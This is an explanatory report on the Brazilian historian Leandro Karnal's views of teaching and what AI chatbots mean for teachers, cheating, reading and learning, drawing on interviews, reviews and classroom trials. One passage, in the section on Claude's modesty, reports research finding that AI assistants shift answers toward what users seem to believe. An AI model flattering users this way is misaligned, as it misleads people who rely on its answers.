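# Leandro Karnal on artificial intelligence, education and the future of teachers

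## Who is Leandro Karnal, and where has Karnal spoken about AI and schools?

Leandro Karnal is a Brazilian historian, writer and television commentator who taught at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), in São Paulo state, until 2019. He took his first degree in history at Unisinos, a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, and finished a doctorate in social history at the University of São Paulo in 1994. His thesis dealt with religious representation in sixteenth-century Brazil and Mexico, and several of his scholarly books cover related subjects, including the conquest of Mexico and the arrival of the Jesuit missionary José de Anchieta in Brazil.

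Karnal has also written books for a wider public. Unicamp's short press notice *Leandro Karnal exposes violent roots of Brazilian society* (2017) lists his histories of the United States alongside a book on sin and forgiveness, a co-written book on happiness and a book of advice for new teachers. In 2020, the year after he left the university, he became a co-host of CNN Tonight, a nightly commentary programme on CNN Brasil. He also lectures around the country, often to people with no connection to history or schools. Agência iNFRA's *É hora da gente pensar que ser inteligente é ser ético*, for example, announced him as the opening speaker at a roads industry congress.

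Academics have started to study Karnal's public career. Dantas, in *Leandro Karnal, historiador da atualidade*, treats Karnal's YouTube channel as an example of historians working on a fast and widely accessible platform. Nicolazzi (2018), in *Muito além das virtudes epistêmicas*, uses two episodes involving Karnal to argue that historians who address the public take on an ethical responsibility that the discipline's standards of knowledge don't cover. That seems right, and it applies even more to AI, which Karnal discusses as an experienced teacher and well-read generalist who has not done his own research on the technology. He has much more standing on teaching. In addition to his university post, he spent many years training teachers for the public school system and writing classroom materials.

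### The book for young teachers

Karnal published *Conversas com um jovem professor* ("Conversations with a Young Teacher") in 2012, after about thirty years of teaching in public and private classrooms at several levels. His sister Rose Karnal, a schoolteacher with similar experience, wrote the chapter on discipline. The book has eight chapters, each ending with a short discussion of a film about education. According to the historian Débora Regina Vogt, who reviewed it, Karnal wanted to teach the practical work of teaching rather than debate theories of education.

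Karnal's advice is mostly practical and begins with the teacher's own condition. A bad night's sleep or an unpaid bill can ruin a lesson, and a teacher who notices this before class will cope better. Lessons need preparation, but a short plan with a clear goal does more good than an enormous one, which is often useless. Karnal compares a lesson to craft work, in that it is meticulous, sensitive to the people in the room, and never guaranteed to succeed.

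Karnal puts the student at the centre of education and insists that a student is never the problem, though the student's behaviour may be, just as a doctor treats the disease without seeing the patient as the problem. Students' reactions to a lesson give the teacher a diagnosis and a starting point, but the teacher still has to move them on from there.

The second chapter is about teachers' mistakes, which Oliveira (2015) goes through in a review that shares the book's title, *Conversas com um jovem professor*. Teachers mishandle authority and assessment, lose patience with difficult students, compete when they shouldn't, and give up on people. Karnal is blunt about the last of these: "The problem student needs us, not the brilliant one." Some of the examples are his own. Vogt mentions his account of making a cutting remark to a student who had annoyed him one morning and feeling victorious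 afterwards. Karnal also admits to pulling faces while reading out a student's name. He concludes that teachers have to remember that they are the adults in the room.

The book also has a chapter on testing, which matters later in this report because chatbots have made written assessment much harder. Karnal warns that teachers can use exams to take revenge and then invent respectable reasons for making them so hard. He recalls a colleague who justified a student's mark of seven by saying that the student had the face of a seven. The other teachers agreed, but Karnal says this was not a valid criterion. He thinks a good test should make students use what they know, since pure memorisation is tiring and usually pointless, and that it also measures the teacher.

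The chapters on creativity and technology are the closest the book comes to discussing AI. Karnal is skeptical of both as miracle cures for bored students. Creative lessons take far more work than ordinary ones, so nobody can give one every day, and a plain lecture is usually enough. He does grant that surprise and emotion help people remember. Vogt reports that Karnal calls it a crass error to believe that equipment improves a lesson simply by being there. A teacher who puts pictures on a slide only to illustrate a talk wastes most of what they offer, and could instead ask how and why someone composed an image.

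Oliveira describes the same chapter more warmly, saying that Karnal favours technology in class as long as it doesn't take over the lesson, thinks schools can't avoid it, and wants it to make students more independent. The two descriptions are compatible, but they give rather different impressions of Karnal.

The book draws on Karnal's long experience rather than on research, and he warns readers that no solution works for everyone. It does show that he had formed his picture of the good teacher a decade before chatbots could write essays. He describes someone who notices the mood of a class, stays calm, prepares, judges fairly and refuses to give up on anyone, and very little of the description concerns delivering information.

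### The 2015 interview

Three years later Karnal returned to Unisinos to speak to about a thousand trainee teachers about why one should go on being a teacher, a topic close to the title of the book's last chapter. Before the talk he gave a long interview to IHU On-Line (2015), a publication based at the university, which published it as questions and answers on 4 May. Much of the interview is about President Dilma Rousseff's troubles and the philosopher Michel Foucault, but the part on schools is the fullest statement of his views on teaching, in his own words, found for this report.

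He defines a lesson as a personal interaction that passes on enthusiasm. The setting hardly matters, he says, and a class can meet under a tree. A good teacher can make up for the lack of a laboratory, but even the best laboratory is wasted with a bad teacher. Students can also tell when enthusiasm is fake. If a teacher of Portuguese calls *Os Lusíadas*, Portugal's national epic, essential reading but never seems to read anything, a bright student will conclude that adults just have to say such things.

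In the same answer, Karnal also criticizes teachers, saying that nearly all of those now working are failing to pass on any joy in their subjects. He puts much of the blame on how Brazil treats the profession. Teaching has little prestige and comparatively poor pay, and the entrance exam for a degree in education is generally easier than the one for medicine or law. Many people think of a teacher as a "luxury babysitter", and families talk their children out of the profession.

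Karnal also says that when a doctor or an engineer makes a mistake, everybody soon knows, but a teacher's mistake may surface twenty years later, when a doctoral student of thirty still puts a written accent in the wrong place. Because nobody traces the failure back to the classroom, teachers can come to feel that what they do makes no difference. His remedy is an education plan that looks thirty to fifty years ahead and survives changes of minister.

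Karnal also criticizes the traditional classroom. He calls it probably the most archaic space people have ever created, and thinks the Catholic mass has changed more in three hundred years than the school lesson has. He objects to rushing through the whole syllabus, from the Stone Age to the present. He says it makes no difference whether a history teacher covers the Byzantine Empire or the Vietnam War, as long as the students end up thinking.

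Karnal is also relaxed about changes in writing tools. He recalls that Brazilian banks once refused cheques written in ballpoint because they distrusted the new pen, and he describes a school in the United States where children learned to write on tablets. When a visitor asked what the children would do without a tablet, a teacher replied that they would not write, just as the visitor would not write without a pen. Karnal admits that he misses the fountain pen he learned with, and attributes this to age.

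The passage most relevant to AI is about the internet. Karnal argues that school has to start from the student's world and then build something different, because the world outside already supplies plenty of speed and superficiality. His main example is the ability to pick out what is correct or critical from the mass of information online. He thinks only school can teach this, since neither the computer nor the student's friends will.

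### Chatbots, and the one dated statement on AI

Everything so far predates the tools that now worry teachers. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts it after errors until its predictions become fluent and often well informed. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot is a language model that people use by conversing with it, such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, or Claude, from its rival Anthropic.

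Chatbots differ from ordinary web search in a way that matters for schools. A search, at least in its older form, returns a list of pages that other people wrote, and the student still has to open them, compare them and decide what to believe. A chatbot can return a finished paragraph. In 2015 Karnal wanted students to see the computer as a box of information they could take what they wanted from. That image suits a search engine well, but a chatbot less so, because a chatbot also does some of the choosing and all of the writing. His remarks may apply to the new tools, but somebody has to make that argument, because he wasn't talking about ChatGPT in 2015.

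The search for this reference found only one dated statement by Karnal about AI, and it concerns literature. The Brazilian news portal Terra published *IA pode substituir os grandes escritores?* ("Can AI replace the great writers?") on 2 August 2026, under licence from the lifestyle title *Bons Fluidos*. In it, Sara Tamayoci Nader describes a conversation Karnal had with Claude about the future of great novels and shared with his followers on Instagram. The article doesn't give the date of the post.

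The search found no dated talk, interview, column or video in which Karnal discusses AI in schools. However, it covered only general web and news results, not his newspaper columns, his CNN Brasil appearances, his YouTube and Instagram channels, or local reports from education congresses and book fairs. Those are the places where one would expect to find a remark about teachers and AI. Karnal often speaks in public, and often to teachers, so it would be a little surprising if he had never made one.

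### How far to trust the record

The 2015 interview is the most reliable item because it prints Karnal's answers at length next to the questions. It also shows why short clips of him can mislead. In his answer on the future of education, he first calls the classroom archaic and almost unbearable. He then remarks that he is about to contradict what he has seemed to be saying, and argues that school must push back against the speed of digital communication. A clip of only the first part would make him sound as if he wants to modernise everything, while a clip of only the second would make him sound like a traditionalist.

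The reviews of the 2012 book are good evidence of its main themes but weaker evidence of its exact wording, except where Oliveira quotes it with page numbers. Vogt writes that Karnal treats the student's outlook as the point of departure and not the point of arrival. Karnal used almost the same wording with IHU On-Line three years later, so Vogt's paraphrase is faithful on that point.

The 2026 article needs the most care. It is a journalist's paraphrase of a social media post in which Karnal makes an observation about past novelists and asks a question, and Claude generates most of the reflections that follow. A reader who skims it could easily credit Karnal with Claude's sentences. He may well agree with them, since he chose to share the exchange, but sharing a reply is weaker evidence of a belief than stating it. A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user words the question, so the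 exchange isn't independent support for any view Karnal already held.

Quotations also circulate on social media with a famous name and a photograph attached. If a quotation attributed to Karnal has no date, place or recording, nobody can tell whether he said it, or whether he said it about AI. A plausible style is weak evidence, especially now that any chatbot can passably imitate a well-known lecturer in seconds.

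## Does Karnal think AI will replace teachers?

No dated source was found in which Karnal says whether AI will replace teachers. A guess based on his older remarks on teaching is that he would call good teachers irreplaceable but say much less in defence of bad ones.

### The argument his older views support

The argument starts from two views in the 2015 interview with IHU On-Line, that a lesson is a personal interaction that passes on enthusiasm and that the choice of facts matters little as long as students end up thinking. If those views are right, a machine could take over a fair amount of the job by supplying the facts and covering the syllabus, and Karnal would probably not regret losing either task. He would keep human mediation, which is the choosing, explaining, questioning, correcting and encouraging that a teacher does between a student and the material. A teacher who visibly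 loves a book shows students that an adult can love it. A chatbot can produce an enthusiastic paragraph about *Os Lusíadas*, but students know it has never read the poem for pleasure.

This is a decent argument, but it has two weak points. First, it includes explaining, questioning and correcting among the things that need a person, but the point about enthusiasm doesn't show that they do. A bored teacher can correct an essay well, and a program might too. Second, Karnal said in the same interview that nearly all working teachers fail to pass on any joy in their subjects. If joy is what makes a teacher irreplaceable, his argument covers only the few who have it, and most of the profession could still be replaced. He could reply that better pay and training can restore a discouraged teacher's joy, while a chatbot never had any. That may be true, but it is an argument for improving teachers,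 and a school deciding what to buy next year will compare the software with the teachers it has.

A similar argument appears in Karnal's conversation with Claude about novels, though it came from Claude's side. According to Terra, Karnal pointed out that Dostoevsky, Balzac, Machado de Assis and Clarice Lispector all wrote without anything like AI, and asked whether great novels would still appear as use of these tools grows. Claude's reply was that it could not write *Crime and Punishment*. The reply listed Dostoevsky's death sentence, bad health, bereavements and money troubles, and attributed a masterpiece to one person's experience rather than the average of available knowledge.

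This argument about literature doesn't transfer very well to the classroom. It hardly matters if most novels are mediocre as long as a few books are extraordinary, but schools need millions of adequate lessons every day. A program that could never write a masterpiece might still explain fractions better than a tired substitute teacher. A chatbot's statement about its own limits is also poor evidence of those limits, since training shapes how it describes itself.

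### Three claims that people run together

"AI won't replace teachers" can mean that AI cannot teach well, that AI should not teach alone, or that schools will not dismiss teachers. People often confuse these claims, but each can be true while the others are false.

Experiments on how students learn can answer much of the question of whether AI can teach well. In *Entre o digital e as digitais*, Coppi and Carvalho dispute a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT would replace classroom teachers within some years, distinguishing teaching from transmitting content. Karnal would presumably agree with that distinction. But it counts against the forecast only if the software can only transmit content, and a chatbot can also ask students to explain their answers.

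Whether AI should teach alone depends partly on what schools are for. *Education and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI should support teaching but not run it, and warns that indiscriminate use can harm both learning and a student's wider development. Its model is the curriculum at the Jacarezinho campus of the Federal Institute of Paraná, which aims for individual attention and student autonomy while keeping the teacher as mediator. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that software would produce higher test scores. But children also learn at school how to disagree with someone and how to behave around people they didn't choose, which an algebra test doesn't measure.

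Whether schools will dismiss teachers depends on budgets, laws, unions and parents. A school can dismiss an excellent teacher because it has run out of money, or keep an incompetent one because she has tenure. Evidence about how well chatbots teach is therefore less useful for predicting job losses than people on either side of the debate tend to assume.

### Print, calculators and television

Karnal does not compare AI with print or the calculator in any dated source found for this report. The closest he comes is in his 2015 stories about ballpoint pens and tablets, which suggest that adults mistake the tools they grew up with for the skill itself. Many other people use print and calculators to reassure teachers about AI, so the comparisons are still worth testing.

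Print looks like the most encouraging precedent for teachers. Medieval university teachers spent much of their time reading texts aloud and commenting on them, because few students could afford books. Lectures survived even after cheap books removed that reason for them, and the expansion of schooling in the nineteenth century relied on both printed textbooks and huge numbers of new teachers. Books made teachers more useful, because somebody had to teach children to read them and help when they got stuck.

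There is better data on calculators. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 research reports. Students of average ability who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper work, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies. Computation and problem solving improved when students had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no general harm.

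Mathematics teachers did not disappear either. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the number of pupils per teacher in American public schools fell from about 22 in 1970 to about 17 in 1990, roughly the period when calculators spread. Calculators didn't cause the fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine that does arithmetic will replace teachers.

But nearly all the calculator studies took place in classrooms with a teacher, so they show that a tool can help when a person runs the lesson, not that the person was necessary. Calculators and print also can't do most of what a teacher does. A calculator gives 391 for 17 times 23 without explaining why, while a chatbot can break the multiplication into steps, detect that the student forgot to carry, and set and mark another problem. The failure of calculators and print to replace teachers is therefore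 only weak evidence about a tool that does some of the mediating.

Television is a better comparison, since a broadcast can at least explain. In 1968 Mexico began Telesecundaria, a system of mostly rural lower secondary schools built around televised lessons. One teacher covers all the subjects, which specialists would teach in an ordinary secondary school, and the broadcasts and printed guides supply much of the expertise. Navarro-Sola (2021), in *Secondary Schools with Televised Lessons*, found that opening these schools raised enrolment and later earnings.

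This example should worry teachers about as much as it reassures them. Mexico kept an adult in every room, which fits the view that children need one, but it ran the schools with far fewer specialists than schools usually need. Many of the villages had no secondary school before, so the broadcasts mostly stood in for teachers nobody had hired. If AI follows this path, there will still be teachers, but far fewer of them will have degrees in specialist subjects such as chemistry.

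### What the trials found

Defenders of human mediation like to cite the World Bank trial in Nigeria, which *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti, Barron Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes. For six weeks in 2024, secondary students in Benin City attended after-school English sessions twice a week. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers introduced each topic, suggested prompts and kept the work on track. The researchers assigned places at random.

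Students with a place in the program scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. The gain in English alone was about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, which is a large effect for six weeks. Students who came to more sessions also gained more.

The trial can't show that either the chatbot or the teachers were essential, however. No group used the chatbot without a teacher, and the comparison students got no extra lessons at all, so twelve sessions with a teacher and grammar exercises might have helped too. The result does show that the combination of extra lessons, teachers and chatbot worked in ordinary public schools, where equipment and electricity are obstacles.

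The best-known evidence on the other side is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard experiment with 194 students in an introductory physics course. One week, half of them studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half learned the same material in class through problem solving and group discussion. The next week the halves swapped. Median learning gains with the tutor were more than double those in class, and students typically spent less time, about 49 minutes compared with an hour. They also reported feeling more engaged with the tutor.

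That is a serious result, particularly because the comparison was a well-designed lesson given by experienced instructors. It undercuts the claim that AI cannot teach well. But the tutor depended on a great deal of human work. The instructors wrote its instructions, gave it worked solutions so that it wouldn't make things up, and had it lead students through one step at a time. The mediation had moved from the classroom to the design stage. This is not very reassuring for teachers' jobs, since a few people can design a tutor that thousands of students use. The experiment also covered only two lessons, and its participants were Harvard undergraduates with a course to pass, who need much less supervision than most students.

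Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi (2025) tested a combination of AI and human tutoring in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. In five British secondary schools, 165 students got help with mathematics by text chat. For some of them, a language model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with little or no editing. After AI help, students solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% after help from a human tutor working alone. The sample was small, so the five-point advantage could easily shrink. The approval rate is more informative, because it suggests that tutors often changed almost nothing in short exchanges about mathematics.

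AI can also improve human tutors. In the *Tutor CoPilot* trial, Wang, Ribeiro, Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave some of a group of 900 tutors a system that suggested what to say next. These tutors' students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points among students of the lowest-rated tutors. Weaker tutors became much better by following suggestions, which is evidence against the idea that good teaching comes from a rare personal gift.

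All these trials put students in front of the software and had some way of keeping them there, which is harder in ordinary use. In *The 5 Percent Problem*, Holt (2024) looked at studies of online mathematics programs that reported impressive gains for students who used them as recommended, and found that only about 5% of students did. Those programs were mostly older and duller than a current chatbot, and a better tutor might hold attention longer. But most teenagers do extra algebra because an adult they know will ask about it, not because it is available. Karnal's teacher, who notices the mood of a class and refuses to give up on anyone, has a clear advantage in getting students to do the work, and this has little to do with the quality of explanations.

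Evidence from Brazil supports the same conclusion. In *The impacts of remote learning in secondary education during the pandemic in Brazil*, Lichand, Doria, Leal-Neto and colleagues (2022) estimated that secondary students in São Paulo state learned only about a quarter of what they would have learned in person, and that their risk of dropping out more than quadrupled. This suggests that students need somewhere to go and somebody who notices when they don't turn up. It doesn't show that software teaches worse than people, because human teachers were still teaching the classes through a screen. Karnal said that a class could meet under a tree, and meeting in person does seem to matter.

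Surveys of which teacher students prefer are limited evidence on this question. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that physics students learned more in active classes than in fluent lectures, but felt they had learned less. Chatbots are also very fluent, so if students rate one above their teacher for clarity or patience, their ratings may be sincere but a poor guide to what they will remember later.

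### Dismissing teachers to save money

One objection to all of this doesn't depend on any trial. An employer who wants to cut costs could replace teachers with software that teaches less well than they do, as long as it is cheap and good enough that students keep paying or voters don't complain.

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the investigative news outlet Agência Pública reported in *Laureate usa robôs no lugar de professores sem que alunos saibam* that the private university group Laureate was using software to mark written work in its distance courses in Brazil without telling students. Weeks later the outlet reported that the group had dismissed teachers from those courses. Laureate did not have to prove that the software marked as well as the teachers did.

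State schools can't do this so openly, because their permanent teachers are civil servants and hard to dismiss. But the education organisation Todos Pela Educação found that slightly over half of the teachers in Brazil's state networks were on temporary contracts in 2023. A government can let those contracts run out and put larger classes in front of screens without firing anyone.

No dated reply by Karnal to this objection has turned up, and one of his own observations strengthens it. He told IHU On-Line that it takes a long time for anyone to notice a teacher's mistakes. The same delay protects whoever buys the software, because the savings appear in this year's budget but any damage would not appear until about 2045, after the official who signed the contract had retired.

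The education plan Karnal calls for, one that outlasts individual ministers, would help a little because it would give someone a reason to care about results in 2045. But a government could still plan thirty years of cheap schooling instead of good schooling. Low pay makes Brazilian teachers less tempting to replace, since there is less salary to save, but low pay also drives people out of the profession and leaves posts empty.

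Replacement will probably begin with those empty posts. UNESCO's *Global Report on Teachers* (2024) estimated that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030. For a child with no physics teacher, a chatbot and a helpful adult could be a real improvement, and it would be perverse to forbid that to protect a job nobody holds. The danger is that the stopgap becomes permanent, because once a school has taught physics that way for five years, the headteacher will have trouble persuading the treasury to pay for a physics teacher.

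## What does Karnal say about chatbots, cheating, reading and learning to think?

No dated source has turned up in which Karnal gives advice on using chatbots for schoolwork or says which uses are cheating. His older remarks on exams and reading are relevant, though, and his 2026 conversation with Claude was partly about what happens to writers once a machine can write.

### What Brazilian students do

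The *TIC Educação 2024* survey by the research centre Cetic.br found that 70% of Brazilian upper secondary students who were online had used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text or images) for school research. Only 32% had received any guidance on it at school.

Cetic.br also carried out a qualitative study of upper secondary students and teachers for its parent body, the Brazilian Network Information Center (NIC.br). According to NIC.br's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), students use AI tools to research, produce content, organise their studies and finish tasks faster, often without fully understanding how the systems work. The tools give them easier access to information, but the study also found worries about shallow learning and dependence. AI is already in use in many schools without clear guidelines for teaching.

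A fair amount of what teachers call cheating probably happens in classes where nobody has explained the rules. A student who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes every sentence alone may not know whether that is allowed.

### What would count as cheating

Karnal's 2015 stories about ballpoint pens and tablets suggest one way to judge whether using a chatbot is cheating, which is to ask what the exercise is for. He didn't mind a child writing on a tablet, presumably because the lesson was never about forming letters with a pen. By the same reasoning, a student who has a chatbot translate a French document for a history essay has done nothing wrong, but doing the same in a French class would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

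The doctoral students Karnal described to IHU On-Line, who misplaced an accent, show how hard this is to apply. The accent is the *crase*, which marks where the preposition *a* has merged with a feminine article, and the students put it before a verb or a masculine pronoun, where that article can't appear. A chatbot now fixes the accent instantly, so the teacher's failure might never be noticed. Perhaps that's fine, and the *crase* will fall out of use. But a writer has to see how the sentence fits together to place the accent correctly, and a student who can't see that will have other problems that don't show up in the accents.

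Schools can respond by banning chatbots, by changing how they assess students or by setting better questions. A ban is hard to enforce on work done at home. Brazil has restricted phones in schools by federal law since January 2025, but the law doesn't cover essays written at home. Teachers are also bad at spotting AI-written work. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham, Clarke and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to psychology exams at a British university under invented student names. Markers failed to flag 94% of them and on average gave them better grades than the real students got. A teacher who marks an essay down because it sounds like a chatbot is acting much like Karnal's colleague, who gave a student a seven for having the face of a seven.

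Karnal would probably favor better questions, since he wanted tests to make students use what they know. That was good advice in 2012 and still is, but it no longer protects take-home work from cheating, because current chatbots can write an argument about as easily as they can give a date.

That leaves assessment in the teacher's presence, which works but takes time. Ten minutes of oral questioning for each student in a class of 35 takes almost six hours, and a teacher with eight such classes would need about 47 hours for one round. It is quicker to have students write the first draft in class, or to question a few of them, chosen at random, about essays they have handed in. Such questioning also fits Karnal's view that a test measures the teacher, since a class that can't explain its own essays has probably had little practice at explaining.

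### Why he cares about reading

In scattered remarks on reading, Karnal says he thinks students pick up the habit of reading from adults who visibly have it. He wants school to teach them to tell good information from bad, and he wants it to resist the speed of digital life. His concern about speed has lasted. Eleven years after he raised it at Unisinos, the summary line above the Terra article says he reflects on the future of reading in an ever faster world.

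He also said that it makes no difference whether students learn about Byzantium or Vietnam as long as they end up thinking. If that is true of history, it should also be true of novels, which would explain what is wrong with reading a chatbot's summary instead of the book. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* spend hundreds of pages inside the head of Raskolnikov, a former student with a theory about why he is allowed to kill. They have to take the theory seriously enough to follow him and also notice where it fails, without much help from the narrator. Someone who reads only an accurate summary learns that he kills a pawnbroker and eventually confesses, but misses nearly all of that thinking.

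A good film or a long debate with a friend might train the same patience as reading, so this argument doesn't show that books are necessary. Karnal himself ended each chapter of his book for teachers with a film.

### The conversation with Claude

The novel also came up in the exchange with Claude that Terra paraphrased in August 2026. The original video has not turned up.

In his short part, Karnal named Dostoevsky, Balzac, Machado de Assis and Clarice Lispector, who all wrote without AI, and asked whether great novels would still appear.

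The rest came from Claude, which replied that it could not write *Crime and Punishment* because a masterpiece comes from a singular life, not from the average of available knowledge. The article then contrasts AI, which organises information and finds patterns, with writers, who turn emotion and conflict into stories. The journalist presents this contrast as implied by the reply, so it isn't a quotation from Karnal and may not be one from Claude either.

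Claude's reply doesn't really answer Karnal's question. He asked whether great novels would still appear in a world full of AI, which is at least partly about human writers, but Claude discussed whether it could write one itself. The headline makes the same switch by asking whether AI can replace the great writers. These are different questions, because even if AI can't write a masterpiece, it could still stop people from learning to write one.

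### Why Claude's modesty proves little

When someone asks a language model about its limits, it has no record of its own attempts at novels to consult. It generates a plausible answer from its training, which includes a lot of writing about what computers can't do, much of it about older and weaker systems. Its developers also train it to describe itself in a certain way, and users like modesty. The wording matters too, and a question that opens with four of the greatest names in fiction encourages a humble reply. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants tended to shift their answers towards what the user seemed to believe.

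Models do have some self-knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues (2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to test questions were right. The researchers could check those estimates against an answer key, but no such check exists for a model's estimate of whether it could write *Crime and Punishment*.

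The claim about averages is easier to test, and it is wrong as a general account of what AI can do. A model trained to predict text learns which continuations fit a particular context, and in some contexts a strange continuation fits best, so learning to predict text doesn't mean learning to produce the average text. Developers then train models further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding whatever succeeds, however unusual.

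AI's results in mathematics are hard to describe as averages of available knowledge, which did not contain the answers. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to come from brute-force search. In May, The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

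This doesn't show that Claude could write a great novel. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and learn which ones work. Nobody has a comparable check for novels. So Claude's conclusion might be true even though the reason it gave is bad.

The other half of the reason, that a masterpiece comes from a singular life, is also weaker than it sounds. Many people have suffered as Dostoevsky did without writing anything worth reading. Machado de Assis, who was on Karnal's list, had a poor childhood and epilepsy, but he spent decades as a civil servant in Rio de Janeiro and hardly left the region. If his life was singular enough for a masterpiece, so are most lives, so biography doesn't explain much about who writes one.

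Three days after the Terra article, the magazine *Veja* ran a column that seems to contradict Claude more directly. Leme (2026), in *Leitores preferem histórias escritas por IA às de autores humanos*, described research in which 2,587 participants read texts by ChatGPT and by people, and preferred the AI's stories. The result is striking, but it concerns readers' immediate preferences. Many of them would probably also prefer a decent thriller to Dostoevsky, but a masterpiece has to still be good when reread.

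A more limited version of the worry about averages has better support. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as somewhat more creative, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with, but those stories also resembled one another more. That similarity is a real concern for anyone who hopes for another writer as distinctive as Clarice Lispector.

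### What happens when students stop practising

Karnal's question about people who grow up with these tools is closer to what psychologists call cognitive offloading, handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known school experiment on it, run in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

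Nearly a thousand students attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher reviewed the topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook. A second used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used a version that had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice in its instructions. It was instructed to give hints and withhold answers.

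During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only their books, and students with the tutoring version did 127% better. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had only used books, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well on the exam as those who had only used books.

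GPT-4 got many of these problems wrong, and current models would get almost all of them right. It isn't obvious whether that would help or hurt learning. Correct explanations should teach more than incorrect ones, but a student who knows the answer is always right has even less reason to check it. Bastani and colleagues' explanation, that students used the chatbot as a crutch, doesn't depend on the chatbot making mistakes.

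Research on reading shows a similar pattern. Kreijkes, Kewenig, Kuvalja and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, gave 405 English students aged 14 and 15 two passages on history, Karnal's own subject. Depending on their group, students could question a language model about the text, take notes, or do both. Three days later, they understood and remembered more of a passage if they had taken notes, with or without the model, than if they had only used the model. Most students nevertheless preferred the model and thought it more helpful. Since adding notes to the chatbot restored much of the benefit, the study supports keeping note-taking more than it supports banning chatbots.

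The study that gets the most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), is weaker. It recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions. But it isn't surprising that people don't remember sentences they didn't write, and less brain activity during a task doesn't show lasting damage. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which participants switched conditions, so the study provides very little evidence about longer-term effects.

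Some results are more favourable to AI. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI writing tool wrote better letters without it a day later than those who had practised alone, even though they had put in less effort. The tool probably helped by showing them good examples. Cover letters follow a formula, which people can learn from a good example. A history essay is supposed to make students work out an argument, and reading someone else's probably helps less with that.

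How people use the tool seems to matter a lot. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. In the AI group, programmers who handed over the coding did badly, while those who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored about as well as people who worked without it. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the more curious ones would have done better anyway. Still, the pattern fits the Turkish experiment, in which a chatbot that gave hints did much less harm than one that gave answers.

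### One essay written in two ways

Suppose a teacher asks a class of sixteen-year-olds why the Portuguese court's move to Rio de Janeiro in 1808 helped bring about Brazil's independence in 1822.

One student pastes the question into a chatbot and gets five tidy paragraphs on the opening of the ports in 1808, Brazil's promotion to a kingdom in 1815, the revolution in Porto in 1820 and the king's return to Lisbon the next year. The student changes some words to sound more like a teenager and hands it in. The facts are all right, but the student has made decisions only about vocabulary.

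A second student first writes a weak half-page arguing that the court made Brazil important and so Brazil became independent. The student gives this draft to the same chatbot and tells it to ask one question at a time and write none of the essay. The chatbot asks why, if the court's arrival was the cause, independence took another fourteen years. The student goes back to the textbook and finds that after 1820 the new parliament in Lisbon tried to take away much of what Brazil had gained. The student now argues that the move to Rio mattered because it gave powerful Brazilians something to lose. The chatbot next asks who exactly wanted independence, and the student notices that the draft treats all Brazilians as having the same opinion, although a large part of the population was enslaved.

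The second essay will probably be clumsier than the first, and a teacher who sees only the finished text may well give it a lower mark. A short conversation with both students would reverse that ranking, because the second student would have something to say when asked whether independence would have come in 1822 had the king stayed in Rio.

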